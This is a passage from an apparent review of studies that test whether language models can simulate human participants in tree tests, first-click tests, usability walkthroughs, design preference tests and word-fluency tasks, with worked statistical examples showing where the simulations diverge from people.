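The card-sorting prompts may also have encouraged the fault. The grouping prompt told the model to form categories "based on their similarities" and to choose names that reflected the cards' shared themes or characteristics. A model that puts four card-related pages together is following that instruction literally. The comparison varied the output format and the context but kept the emphasis on similarity, so it can't show how much the wording contributed.

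Removing the word "card" from the bank's labels could help to separate these explanations. The labels would then read "Lost or stolen", "Change your PIN", "Spending limits" and "Travel insurance". If the model's group broke up, the repeated word had probably held it together. If the group survived under a name such as "Debit and credit services", the model was more likely sorting by product type. The bank could then ask the model to group pages that customers would need on the same occasion, and see whether "Lost or stolen" moved to the fraud group. It would have to run the same versions with customers, because they may also sort differently when the labels or instructions change.

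## Finding things on a website: tree tests, first clicks and usability sessions

A team that has drawn up a menu still needs to know whether people can find things in it. The team runs a tree test or a usability session to find out where people get lost, so a simulated participant should get lost in the same places, whereas in a card sort it only needs to group pages as people would.

### The tax authority's menu

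In February 2024, MeasuringU ran a tree test on the website menu of the US tax authority, the IRS, with 33 members of an American online panel. In each of ten tasks, participants chose where they would look for information, such as whether they could pay their taxes with PayPal. The firm also pasted the menu into ChatGPT-4 as a list, told the model to use it as a real person would, and asked for its best guess at the path for each task. In the same conversation, the model also rated how easy an average person would find each task, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). The researchers repeated the conversation five times.

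People found about 51% of the targets. The best participant found nine of the ten, and one found none. ChatGPT found 92% over five runs, with all ten in one run and nine in each of the other four.

The widest known gap between people and ChatGPT was on Task 2, which asked about the form needed by a worker who had income and Social Security withheld. Only 15% of people found the right place, while ChatGPT found it in all five runs. MeasuringU suspects that the task was flawed, because it applies more to employers than to employees and probably few panel members were employers. ChatGPT may have succeeded by linking "withheld" to similar words in the menu. If so, piloting the task with ChatGPT would not have revealed a flaw in the task.

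ChatGPT's ease ratings were closer to people's, averaging 5.5 against 5.1. The two sets of ratings correlated at .62 over the ten tasks (p = .06), but with so few tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to .9. Without Task 2, which people failed most often, the observed correlation would have been .78, so ChatGPT predicted difficulty fairly well except on that task.

People's average ratings put three tasks in the band that MeasuringU labels "difficult". ChatGPT put only one of them there.

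| Task | People's ease rating | ChatGPT's ease rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2: form for a worker with income withheld | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 4: consequences of not paying | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 9: contribution limit for a 401(k), a workplace pension | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Task 9 was also the one people most often chose as the hardest, and the only one ChatGPT got wrong. A single run could have hidden the task's difficulty, because ChatGPT first rated it 6, or "very easy", but its average rating over five runs was 3.8.

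### Seeing the whole menu at once

ChatGPT had an advantage over the 33 people because it could see every label at once. Someone taking a tree test first sees only the top-level labels, which here were File, Pay, Refunds, Credits & Deductions, and Forms & Instructions, and has to open a branch to see what is in it. When the task was to find out whether an electric vehicle could save you tax, ChatGPT could match the question directly to "Clean Energy and Vehicle Credits", while a person first had to decide whether electric vehicles belong under credits, payments or filing.

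MeasuringU had considered this problem and argued that the menu did not obviously contain the answers. That is true of the PayPal task, since no label mentions PayPal, but less true of the tasks about penalties and late refunds, because the menu has entries called "Penalties" and "Where's My Refund".

The gap between 92% and 51% therefore has at least two sources, the model's knowledge of tax vocabulary and its ability to see the whole menu at once, and the experiment can't separate them. A fairer version would show the model the five top-level labels, let it choose one, reveal the next level and allow it to go back. The team would also learn which branch the model opened first, which matters to designers because a wrong first choice often leads people astray.

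The order of the menu may also affect ChatGPT's answers. When MeasuringU moved the "Credits & Deductions" branch to the top of the list, ChatGPT succeeded in four runs out of five instead of one on Task 9, the only task it had failed repeatedly. With only five runs of each version, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. MeasuringU did not test the reordered menu with people, so we don't know whether it would have helped them.

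### First clicks on 45 tasks

A first-click test avoids the problem of hidden menu levels, because everyone responds to the same static image. Kuric and colleagues repeated 12 first-click studies that UXtweak customers had run, with 3,431 participants, 45 tasks and 120 follow-up questions. Nine studies used desktop websites, two used mobile apps and one used diagrams.

GPT-4.1 received the image, the task, the original instructions and a description of the sample, then estimated how many people would click each area. In early trials the models couldn't give accurate coordinates, so the researchers listed the clickable areas in words, such as a "Sign in" item in the upper right. The list included every element that participants had clicked, plus others that stood out as much. It probably helped the model by letting it compare the task's wording with the list instead of searching the image.

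GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the most popular click in 32 of 45 tasks (71%). The overall pattern of simulated clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53% of tasks. People clicked nine different places per task on average, compared with 5.4 in the simulation.

The researchers also calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of percentages and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was .48. As an invented example, suppose the council asks 100 residents where they would click to renew a parking permit.

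| First click | Residents | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 45 | 94 |
| Roads and transport | 30 | 2 |
| Search box | 15 | 2 |
| Pay for something | 10 | 2 |

The distance between these columns is .48, the same as the study's average. In the simulation, almost everyone goes straight to "Parking", while more than half of the residents start somewhere else. "Parking" is still the most popular first click in both columns, so comparing only the most popular clicks would make this task look like a success.

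GPT-4.1 usually gave the vast majority of its clicks to a single element, which Kuric and colleagues call the "victor". The victor was always related in meaning to the task, but it was not always the correct answer or the one people preferred. Some elements that drew many human clicks, occasionally even the most popular one, received hardly any simulated clicks.

The simulation also missed some of people's mistakes that first-click tests are meant to find. For example, some people clicked a label that resembled the right one but meant something else, and some clicked the contact details or a download when the image did not show what they needed.

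Human clicks were as concentrated as the simulated ones mainly when the task's wording contained part of the correct label. Such tasks make a test less valid, but Kuric and colleagues kept them because practitioners do write them. They probably inflate the model's scores, which might be lower on well-written tasks.

The researchers then varied the model and the prompt.

| | People | GPT-4.1, whole sample in one prompt | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whole sample in one prompt | GPT-4.1, one prompt per person |
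|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different places clicked per task | 9.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Tasks with significantly different clicks | – | 53% | 44% | 96% |
| Average distance from people's clicks | – | .48 | .45 | .58 |

GPT-5.2's small improvements in the last two rows are not significant. Changing the two settings that control the randomness of the model's wording made no significant difference to the clicks, and neither did removing the details of the sample.

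### Answers to the follow-up questions

After a click, researchers often ask how confident people felt or why they chose that place. On questions with fixed answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer matched people's only half the time. Its ratings peaked at the highest or second-highest point of the scale on every question, whereas people's ratings were sometimes evenly spread, negative or split into two groups. It also overestimated how many people had noticed a piece of information, which would mislead a team checking whether people notice a warning.

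The simulated participants' written answers were similar to people's in general meaning but less useful to a designer. People mentioned their own circumstances, options they had considered and rejected, and other words they had looked for. The simulated participants praised the layout in general terms and sometimes described things that did not exist, such as helpful icons, or slow loading in a still image. One task mentioned a family to set the scene, and some simulated answers called the page "family-friendly", although nothing on it was aimed at families.

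### What a wrong simulation costs

Kuric and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic participants can do harm, because a team may believe that a page works when it doesn't, or spend time repairing a problem that the model invented. They also warn that when a label resembles the task, a model predicts the designer's intention better than it predicts users' behaviour. Its results would then confirm the team's assumptions when the test is supposed to challenge them. They fear that practitioners will lose research skills in the longer term.

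They tested only two models, both from one company, and ran each configuration once, after early trials had shown little variation between runs. They don't report how closely two groups of human participants would match each other, so some of the .48 distance is sampling noise. That share is probably small, since the studies averaged about 286 participants. As with the card sorts, the conclusion suits UXtweak's business.

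Kuric and colleagues add that models which fail at such a simple task can't be relied on for usability sessions with many steps. That is plausible but needs separate testing, because a session, unlike a single click, gives a model chances to explore and correct itself.

### Two apps, ten people and sixteen simulated walkthroughs

SimUser, an early system for simulating usability sessions, appeared in 2024. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, report that 20 rounds of SimUser's feedback covered 80% of the usability issues that 48 people found. Because a count of issues does not show whether the simulated users behaved like people, Zhong and colleagues compared the sessions themselves.

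One study used cognitive walkthroughs, in which someone works through tasks on an interface and explains each step. It set six tasks for a language-learning app and six for a travel-booking app. Five people did each set over a video call, telling a researcher where to tap. GPT-4 did each set five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro did each three times, with a second instance of the model acting as the researcher and supplying the next screenshot.

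| Average | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Possible failure points noted | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Altogether, the ten people identified ten places where a user might go wrong. The 16 simulated sessions found three.

This is partly because people explored. One participant who wanted a German podcast looked under "Live", then "Review", then found it under "Explore", explaining that a new user would want to see what each option contained. The model compared the options and went straight to "Explore". People also misremembered things. One looked for the weekly goal setting under the learning plan because she thought she had seen it there, whereas the model had a record of every screen it had visited.

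With a simple first prompt, the model clicked more or less at random and once chose an advertisement to unlock all the courses. The researchers then told it to list the plausible next steps and rate how likely each was to work before choosing. This made the sessions stable but may have removed the guessing that leads people astray. The simple prompt was no better at imitating people, because the model failed often but in different ways than people do.

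In a second study, Zhong and colleagues asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they worked through the tasks. These ratings did predict where people had trouble. The odds that a person had found a screen confusing were 5 to 7.5 times as high if GPT-4 had flagged it. Gemini's odds ratios ranged from 2.2 to 5.5. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If people struggled on 10% of the screens a model didn't flag, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they struggled on about 38% of those it flagged.

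When the models saw the screens one at a time, without the session history, their predictions were much weaker and mostly not significant. For instance, GPT-4 was unsure about a screen for choosing a city because it had no information that filtering by type of activity came later.

Models may therefore contain information about where people struggle that doesn't show up when they do the task themselves. The ease ratings in the IRS test are consistent with this, as is the survey finding that models estimate a population's answers better than they imitate its members. But the evidence for walkthroughs is thin, with only five people per app. The researchers also wrote the tasks around likely failure points they had identified beforehand, which made problems easier to find than in an ordinary app.

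### Equal success by different routes

Simulated participants don't always outperform people. *Same Outcomes, Different Journeys* (Movin, Hauff and colleagues, 2026), a study at Spotify, compared 39 people with a GPT-5 agent that operated the real app. Each of the ten tasks took several steps. One was to find the composer of a Netflix series about chess and play the first track of their newest album. People succeeded in 53% of 150 attempts and the agent in 56% of 39 valid runs.

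The agent would have done better if the researchers had let it use its prior knowledge. GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten tasks without opening the app, so the prompt told it that it knew nothing about music or films. It still took shortcuts in 11 of 50 runs, such as searching for "popcast", the name of a podcast it was supposed to discover first. The researchers excluded these runs, which would have raised the agent's success rate to 62%. A team that tests a well-known site without checks like these may be measuring the model's memory.

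The agent's searches were realistic but less varied than people's. Its first query for a task was about as similar to a person's (.58, where 1 is identical) as two people's queries were to each other (.57). Its queries from different runs were more alike (.75).

The agent moved through the app differently from people. From a podcast's page, people mostly opened an episode (67%), while the agent mostly went back to search (76%). The agent finished in a median of 11 actions, compared with 18 for people. A designer who relied on it would get a fair idea of what people type but might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone uses the links on a podcast's page.

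Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, found a similar split in online shopping. They built a simulated counterpart for each of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus. The simulations matched people's decisions to buy or not well, with an F1 score of 0.9. This score combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted. It can be high simply because most people buy. If 82% did, a simulation that always bought would also score 0.9. Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, and their sequences of actions overlapped little.

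*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports that agents often share people's main goal but make fewer corrections and tend to leave out side goals, such as looking for help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones in customer-service chats. Usability researchers spend much of their attention on corrections, calls for help and complaints, so these omissions matter more than the similar success rates.

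### Why a participant who always succeeds is little use

A test has to separate good designs from bad ones. In the IRS study, people's success rate ranged from 15% on the hardest task to 88% on the easiest, but ChatGPT scored 100% on both. If a new menu had raised the hardest task from 15% to 60%, the model's score could not have shown the improvement.

A team can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount either, because taking off the average gap of about 40 points would make the easiest task look much too hard and leave the hardest looking far too easy. A useful correction would need the human success rate for each task, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

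The tendency to succeed probably comes from how developers make these models. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) point out that most agents learn from examples of completing tasks, without a model of how people behave. More capable agents may therefore be worse stand-ins for human participants. In *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026) ran into a conflict between pursuing a goal and playing a realistic user. They propose separating the part of the system that operates the website from the part that plays the user.

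Gao and colleagues had a coding agent build copies of popular websites and then damage some of them, for instance by making labels inconsistent or actions hard to undo. Training on pairs of intact and damaged sites, along with designers' preferences, made three agents better at judging which version was more usable. Their best agent outperformed much larger models. The training teaches an agent to recognise bad design, which is useful, but these results don't show that the agent gets stuck where a customer would.

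Prompts can also make a model less thorough. In *We Ran an Experiment with Synthetic Users*, Rössler (2026) tested a prototype pricing page for Userbrain, a user-testing company. Rössler co-founded the company and declares the conflict of interest. With a basic prompt, ChatGPT calculated the price of one combination of plans after another. Rössler then told it to scan the page and stop when something looked good enough, and compared five simulated sessions with five real ones.

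On the first task, finding the cheapest option for 20 testers a month, all five simulated users succeeded, but only three of the five people did. The second task asked for the cheapest way to get 15 testers once. All five people and three of the simulated users gave the same wrong answer, $675. They multiplied 15 by the visible price of $45 per tester and didn't notice that a package with extra testers would cost less.

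Rössler's method is partly circular. He adjusted the prompt by judgement until the sessions seemed human, and he considers a prompt good if the model fails where people do. Checking that requires the human sessions that the simulation was meant to replace.

### When a model's failure is informative

If ChatGPT resembles an expert user, as MeasuringU suggests, ordinary users probably won't find a page that it can't find. Task 9 fits this rule, and so does Userbrain's second task, where everyone could see the misleading price on the page. In the Spotify study, people and the agent did worst on the same task. People succeeded in one of 13 attempts, and the agent in none of its four valid runs. The app's content had changed after the researchers wrote the task, which made the right track harder for anyone to find.

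Most of the agreement about difficulty in the Spotify study comes from that one task. Over the eight tasks with several valid runs, the success rates of people and the agent correlate at about .8, but without that task the correlation falls to about .2. Both figures are rough because the agent had only four or five valid runs per task, but they suggest that a model and a person will both fail when the interface itself is a severe obstacle. A model is less likely to fail when people struggle because they don't know tax terms, forget things or lose patience.

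A failure can also come from the model. It may misread a screenshot, get stuck in a loop, or report that a button is missing when it is there. *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, by Touir, Ktata and Soui, adds a second agent that checks each reported problem against the record of the session. This agent verifies that the element existed at that step and that the simulated user acted consistently with its persona, and it reruns doubtful parts.

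On 45 prototypes, the share of reported problems that matched an expert's finding rose from 75% to 91% for one set of usability standards, while the system missed about as many of the experts' problems as before. The comparison was with experts, not users, so customers might never run into a matched problem.

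## Choosing between designs: 29 preference tests

Participants in a preference test choose the design they like best. There is no right answer, so a model can't spoil the result by being too good at the task, as ChatGPT did when it found nearly every page in the tax authority's menu. The team wants to know which design wins and by how much. A 90–10 result is probably safe to act on, while a 52–48 result leaves the team free to decide on other grounds, such as cost.

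Kuric and colleagues tested whether models could predict which designs people would choose. They collected 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, with 2,073 participants and 78 tasks. The designs included web and app screens, notifications, illustrations and different wordings of the same message.

### A baseline and five variations

The simulation followed the steps of the original tests. A prompt gave the model its role, and later prompts contained the designs as images, along with the messages and questions participants had seen. The model chose a design and then answered the follow-up questions.

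In the baseline, GPT-4.1 played the whole population and wrote its votes in batches of 20. Its persona summarised the sample's age, gender, education, personality and anything else the study had recorded. Each of the other five versions changed one setting:

- GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons before answering, replaced GPT-4.1.
- The temperature was 0.2 instead of 1.
- The top-p was 0.2 instead of 1.
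- Each simulated participant had a separate persona and conversation.
- The persona contained no details.

Temperature and top-p control how randomly a model picks each word. A low temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. A top-p of 0.2 limits the choice to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches 20%.

The researchers ran the baseline three times and found no significant differences between runs, so they ran the other versions only once. They had refined the prompts on 14 studies, which may have raised the scores slightly, as with the card sorts.

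### Scoring a vote

Suppose 100 of the council's residents choose between three homepage designs, and a model simulates the same vote.

| Design | Residents | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 45 |
| C | 15 | 15 |

First-choice agreement measures only whether the same design won both votes. Here it didn't, because residents preferred A and the simulation preferred B. Rank agreement is the share of designs with the same rank in both votes. Only C has the same rank in both, third place, so the score is .33.

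Normalised entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread, from 0 when everyone picks the same design to 1 when every design gets the same number of votes. The residents' votes have an entropy of 1.353 bits out of a maximum of 1.585 for three designs, which gives a normalised entropy of .85. The simulation's is .92, so it made the residents look more divided than they were. Entropy doesn't depend on which design is ahead, so a simulation that gave 60 votes to C and 15 to A would also score .85.

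The Jensen–Shannon distance, also used in the first-click study, reflects both the spread and the order. Averaging the two votes gives 50%, 35% and 15%, with an entropy of 1.441 bits. The entropies of the two original votes average 1.405 bits. The distance is the square root of the difference, or .19.

Kuric and colleagues also used a chi-squared test to check whether each pair of votes differed significantly. The result depends on the number of voters as well as the size of the gap. The council's two votes differ significantly with 100 voters on each side, but the same percentages would not with 20.

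### The results

GPT-4.1's votes differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks, and it chose people's favourite design in 53%. Its average rank agreement with people was .53, and the average distance between its votes and theirs was .17. GPT-5.2's votes differed significantly from people's in 38% of tasks, and it chose their favourite in 65%.

| Version | Tasks with significantly different votes | Normalised entropy |
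|---|---|---|
| People | – | .86 |
| Baseline (GPT-4.1) | 44% | .93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | no significant change |
| Temperature 0.2 | 41% | .94 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 38% | .94 |
| No persona details | 46% | almost the same as the baseline |
| One persona per participant | 91% | .28 |

People's entropy of .86 corresponds to a vote of about 72–28 between two designs. The baseline's .93 corresponds to about 65–35, and the separate personas' .28 to about 95–5.

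Only the separate personas significantly changed the votes, and they made them much worse. Kuric and colleagues conclude that models systematically fail to predict design preferences and that designers should avoid using them for this kind of feedback. Their conclusion covers two separate questions, whether a model can pick the winner and whether it can predict the margin.

### Does the model pick the winner better than chance?

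A 53% match rate would be close to chance only if every task had two designs. With three designs, a random guess finds the favourite a third of the time. GPT-4.1's votes fell on an average of 2.59 different designs per task, so the tasks must have offered at least that many on average. If about 40% of the tasks had two designs and the rest had three, guessing would match the favourite in 40% of them, or about 31 of the 78.

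GPT-4.1 matched the human result on 41 tasks, and guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched it on 51, which guessing would achieve about once in 200 attempts even if every task had offered only two designs. On a scale from guessing (0) to perfect agreement (1), GPT-4.1 scored about .2 and GPT-5.2 about .4. GPT-4.1's rank agreement was also weak, at about .40, which is roughly what a random order would score.

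So the models can predict to some extent which design people will like, but not well enough for a team to rely on them. A perfect score isn't a realistic standard, because a second group of people might choose a different winner. The average study had about 71 participants. If 55% of the public prefer one of two designs, two random groups of 71 will agree on the winner about 68% of the time. As with the card sorts, the researchers did not calculate a human ceiling.

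They also averaged close votes with clear ones. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 to compare pairs of screens that online workers had rated. The models generally agreed with people more often when people's ratings of the two screens were further apart.

Agreement with individual people would be an easier test for a model. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers agreed with each other on only 62% of the interface pairs they had both compared. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with more people than a typical person does. In a 72–28 vote, it matches 72% of voters, while two random voters match each other 60% of the time. This may partly explain why, in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices between life stories better than other people's choices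 did. A design team needs the whole vote, so a second sample of people is the fairer comparison.

### Does it predict the margin?

Predicting an even split every time would score almost as well as GPT-4.1, whose average distance was .17. If people vote 72–28, a 50–50 prediction has a distance of .19 and requires no knowledge of the designs. This comparison is rough because human votes varied between tasks, but it suggests that GPT-4.1's percentages contained little information beyond the fact that opinions differ.

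*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* used an even split across the options as a baseline for opinion surveys. The even split had an error of .36, meaning that 36% of the answers would have to change to match the real distribution. GPT-4 did somewhat better, at .28, when it wrote 30 answers in a row. Giving every vote to the real favourite had an error of about .71. Such measures penalise predictions that are too lopsided much more than predictions that are too even, so a simulation can score fairly well by spreading its answers across the options.

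Some of the 44% of votes that differed significantly would have done so even if the simulation were as good as a second human sample. Kuric and colleagues name a goodness-of-fit test, which ordinarily treats one set of percentages as exact, although both come from samples. If two equal groups of people from the same population voted, that test would find a significant difference about 17% of the time with two designs and 22% with three. The distance between two such groups of 71 people would typically be about .06 to .09 by chance, so the baseline's .17 is about twice that.

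The evidence therefore supports a strong conclusion about margins and a weaker one about which design wins. A team would learn almost nothing from the baseline simulation about how far ahead a design is.

### What 78 tasks can show about the newer model

Kuric and colleagues predicted that the choice of model would make no difference, and took the lack of a significant difference as support. But a non-significant result can also mean the study was too small to detect an improvement.

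The comparison of the two models' shares of significantly different votes treated each model as if it had its own set of 78 tasks. The same method gives a p-value of about .14 for the rise in first-choice agreement from 53% to 65%. The data are compatible with GPT-5.2 being anywhere from 3 points worse to 28 points better. If the true improvement were 12 or 13 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. Detecting it reliably would take about 230 tasks.

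Both models voted on the same tasks, so a paired test would be more suitable. It would use only the tasks where one model matched people's favourite and the other didn't. GPT-5.2 matched the favourite on ten more tasks than the other model. If GPT-5.2 alone matched it on 15 tasks and the other model alone on five, the p-value would be .04. If those counts were 20 and ten, it would be .10. The researchers give only the totals, so we can't tell which is closer to the actual split. Tasks from the same study also tend to resemble each other, so these 78 tasks provide weaker evidence than 78 unrelated ones would.

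To show that two models perform equally well, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the data rule out a larger one. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from Squoosh, which sells predictions of A/B tests, did this for two Gemini models. An A/B test shows two versions of a live page to different visitors and records which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. The models predicted the winners of the same 159 tests, with kappas of .21 for the cheaper model and .18 for the more expensive one. The uncertainty range for the difference, from −.15 to +.08, lay within the company's margin of ±.20. That margin was generous, almost as large as the cheaper model's kappa, but the method was sound.

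By this standard, the preference tests can't show that GPT-5.2 is no better than GPT-4.1 at picking the winner. But lowering temperature and top-p is unlikely to have a meaningful effect on the spread of votes, because entropy was .94 with the lower settings and .93 without them, and it varied little between tasks.

The result for persona details is also plausible but limited, because many of the original studies had no specific audience. Their "detailed" persona described the general public, which a model would probably assume anyway. Detail appeared to matter more in *SimGym* (2026), where simulated shoppers tried pages from 50 online shops. With full buyer profiles, the simulations predicted the direction of change in how often people added products to their baskets for 77% of shops, compared with 51% when the model knew only which product to look for. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned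 Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, Amazon, 2026) reports 75% to 80% accuracy on 40 tests with personas based on customers' behaviour. How good that is depends on how often the new version won. In Squoosh's collection, always choosing the new version would have been right 76% of the time.

### Why the votes were too even in one version and nearly unanimous in another

The baseline exaggerated disagreement, but simulated first clicks and individually simulated voters showed too little of it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that simulated survey answers were narrower than people's and used fewer of the available options. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) found instead that models gave rare options too much weight.

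The way a researcher asks for the answers can produce either error. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* by asking 11 models to generate outcomes in which one result should occur 70% of the time. When the models wrote 1,000 outcomes in a single reply, eight models came within 10 percentage points of the target. When they gave one outcome in each of 1,000 separate replies, eight models missed by 27 points or more, where always giving the more likely result would miss by 30.

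Separate personas work like the separate requests. If the model rates design A slightly more attractive, nearly every simulated participant chooses A, because each conversation produces the most likely answer without access to the others. When the model writes 20 votes in one reply, it has the earlier votes in its context and can vary the later ones. It is also prompted to represent a population, which implies that people will disagree.

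This would also explain why a low temperature didn't make the baseline's votes less even. Temperature affects how much one list of 20 votes differs from the next, but if the most likely list is already a mixture, the votes within it still vary.

The mixture is still the model's estimate of how divided people are. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the prompt gave the correct percentage, but in a preference test the model has to estimate it from the images. GPT-4.1 apparently estimated that people were fairly divided on nearly every task. Its entropy varied only half as much between tasks as people's did, so it separated clear favourites from close contests poorly. In a few tasks, though, the simulation was unanimous where people were evenly divided.

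An overly even vote could harm a design team more than a falsely unanimous one, which at least looks suspicious. Kuric and colleagues point out that if all the options look equally good, designers may choose the one they already liked.

### The order of the designs

Models can also favour a design because of its position. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 pairs of designs with known winners from real A/B tests, which Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had collected in *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* GPT-5 chose the winner 90% of the time when it came second, but only 34% of the time when it came first. It was right in both orders for 31% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 26%, where guessing would give 25%. Averaging the two orders gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 62%, which hides most of the effect of position. Bougie, Ye and colleagues' own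 model, trained on human answers, reached 74%.

The direction of the bias varies. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen chose the first image in 45% of cases, compared with the 28% expected without bias. Replacing the letter labels with meaningless codes did not remove the bias.

Kuric and colleagues don't describe shuffling the designs in their simulations, so a preference for certain positions may have affected the votes. A team can check for this by running the same test with the designs in every order. If the winner changes, the vote is weak evidence about the designs.

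Getting the same answer by repeating a prompt in the same order does not show that the answer is correct. Dooskin found that models with different prompts or versions agreed strongly with each other, with kappas of .74 to .88, but their agreement with the real A/B results was only about .2. Similarly, fifteen human experts agreed moderately with each other (.53) but did no better than chance at predicting the results. A/B tests record what visitors do, and preference tests record what people say they like, so a model could be better at one than the other.

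### Reasons for the choices

Kuric and colleagues also compared the written answers to the follow-up questions. The simulated answers scored about .70 for similarity of meaning to people's answers and .25 for similarity of vocabulary. Answers from the other five simulated versions were closer to the baseline's, at about .9 and .4. The models' reasons were therefore more like each other than like people's, even in tasks where the model had picked the right design.

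The researchers then read the answers. Many of the simulated ones praised general qualities such as clarity, or paired a general compliment with an unrelated complaint. Some praised the visibility of buttons even though the buttons were identical in every design. People wrote general comments too, but often backed them up with a specific difference between the designs, such as whether an element was on the left or the right.

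The simulation also left out feedback that a designer would want. The simulated participants never disliked all the options or complained about an unfamiliar word. Real participants, but not simulated ones, said they didn't want to share information that a design asked for and described how a picture made them feel. On complex screens such as dashboards, the models focused on small details that probably mattered little. When the options were different wordings of the same message, the models missed why people preferred one.

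Measures of variety did not show this. The population personas' answers were about as diverse in meaning as people's, which the researchers attribute partly to the nonsensical answers and the overly even votes. If a simulation gives many votes to an unpopular design, it must also generate reasons for liking that design. GPT-5.2's answers were less diverse, although its votes matched people's favourites more often.

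Longer answers are not a sign of more careful thought. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer had 31 words and four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and one theme. But people were almost three times as likely as models to say they wanted their data deleted. A team that judged answers by their number of themes would prefer the models' answers and could miss the request that people made most clearly.

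## Behavioural tasks and surveys: averages and variety

Suppose 100 of the council's residents rate its parking service from 1 to 5. Half give it a 1 and half give it a 5, so the average is 3. If a model simulates the survey and returns 100 ratings of 3, its average is right, but no resident gave that rating, and the council would not find out that half of them gave the lowest one.

Psychologists and market researchers have compared simulated and human answers in far more studies than UX researchers have. Their results show how often a model matches the average human answer but not the variety of answers, and how this can change a study's conclusions.

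### Words beginning with F

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used a task that involves almost no opinion, in which people name as many words beginning with F as they can in one minute. In recordings of 106 English speakers, the average was about 17 words. The researchers then tested 34 models, some with several reasoning settings, for a total of 45 configurations. Each configuration played each of the 106 people in a separate conversation.

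The prompt gave the person's age, years of education and number of correct words. Qiu and colleagues included the word count because models listed far too many words without it, so a simulation deserves little credit for matching the average of 17. Still, 12 of the 45 configurations missed the given numbers by more than 10% of the human average, and GPT-4 Turbo was off by about 57 words per person.

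To measure variety, the researchers divided the number of different words in the whole sample by the total number of words. For example, if three people each name "fish", "fun", "fan" and "fork", the sample has 12 words but only four different ones, a ratio of .33. If the only word they share is "fun", there are ten different words and the ratio is .83. Larger samples contain more repeats, so the ratio is fair only for comparing samples of similar size. All the samples below had about 1,790 words.

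| | Different words | Words that only one participant gave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 | .27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 | .13 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 | .11 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 | .09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 137 | 43 | .08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 62 | 8 | .03 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to people. Both tended to give common words more often, and the correlation between how often a word was given and how common it is in everyday English was .55 for people and .54 for Claude. Of Claude's 226 words, 197 also appeared in the human lists, but people gave 476 words in total, so Claude missed 279 of them. Its lists covered the typical answers well but left out most of the unusual ones.

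Qiu and colleagues also made a table, much like a similarity matrix, of which of the 197 shared words tended to appear in the same person's list. The human and Claude tables correlated at only .22, but a second group of people might not have correlated very highly with the first either, because many words appeared in only a few lists.

Newer models often gave less varied answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 110 different words and Claude 4 Sonnet gave 74. Thinking reduced Claude 4.5 Sonnet's count to 77 but barely changed Claude 4 Sonnet's. GPT-5.2's count rose from 139 with low reasoning effort to 158 with high, so reasoning does not always reduce variety.

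Samples that mixed models used fewer different words than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. The researchers drew each simulated participant at random from up to 33 configurations and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed samples had 179 different words on average and never more than 214. On average, two models shared 74% of the smaller vocabulary, and two Anthropic models shared 90%. A team would probably gain little variety by spreading its personas across several companies' models.

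The study covers one letter in one language. It used a separate prompt for each simulated participant, which also gave the narrowest results in the first-click and preference tests. One prompt for the whole sample might have produced more variety. A second human sample would not have given exactly 476 words either, but it would have been very unlikely to give fewer than half as many.

### When nearly every answer is the same

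*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024), an early attempt to replicate psychology experiments, found a more extreme version of this problem. The study used GPT-3.5 to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had rerun well-known psychology experiments with large human samples. The model was run about 1,000 times per study.

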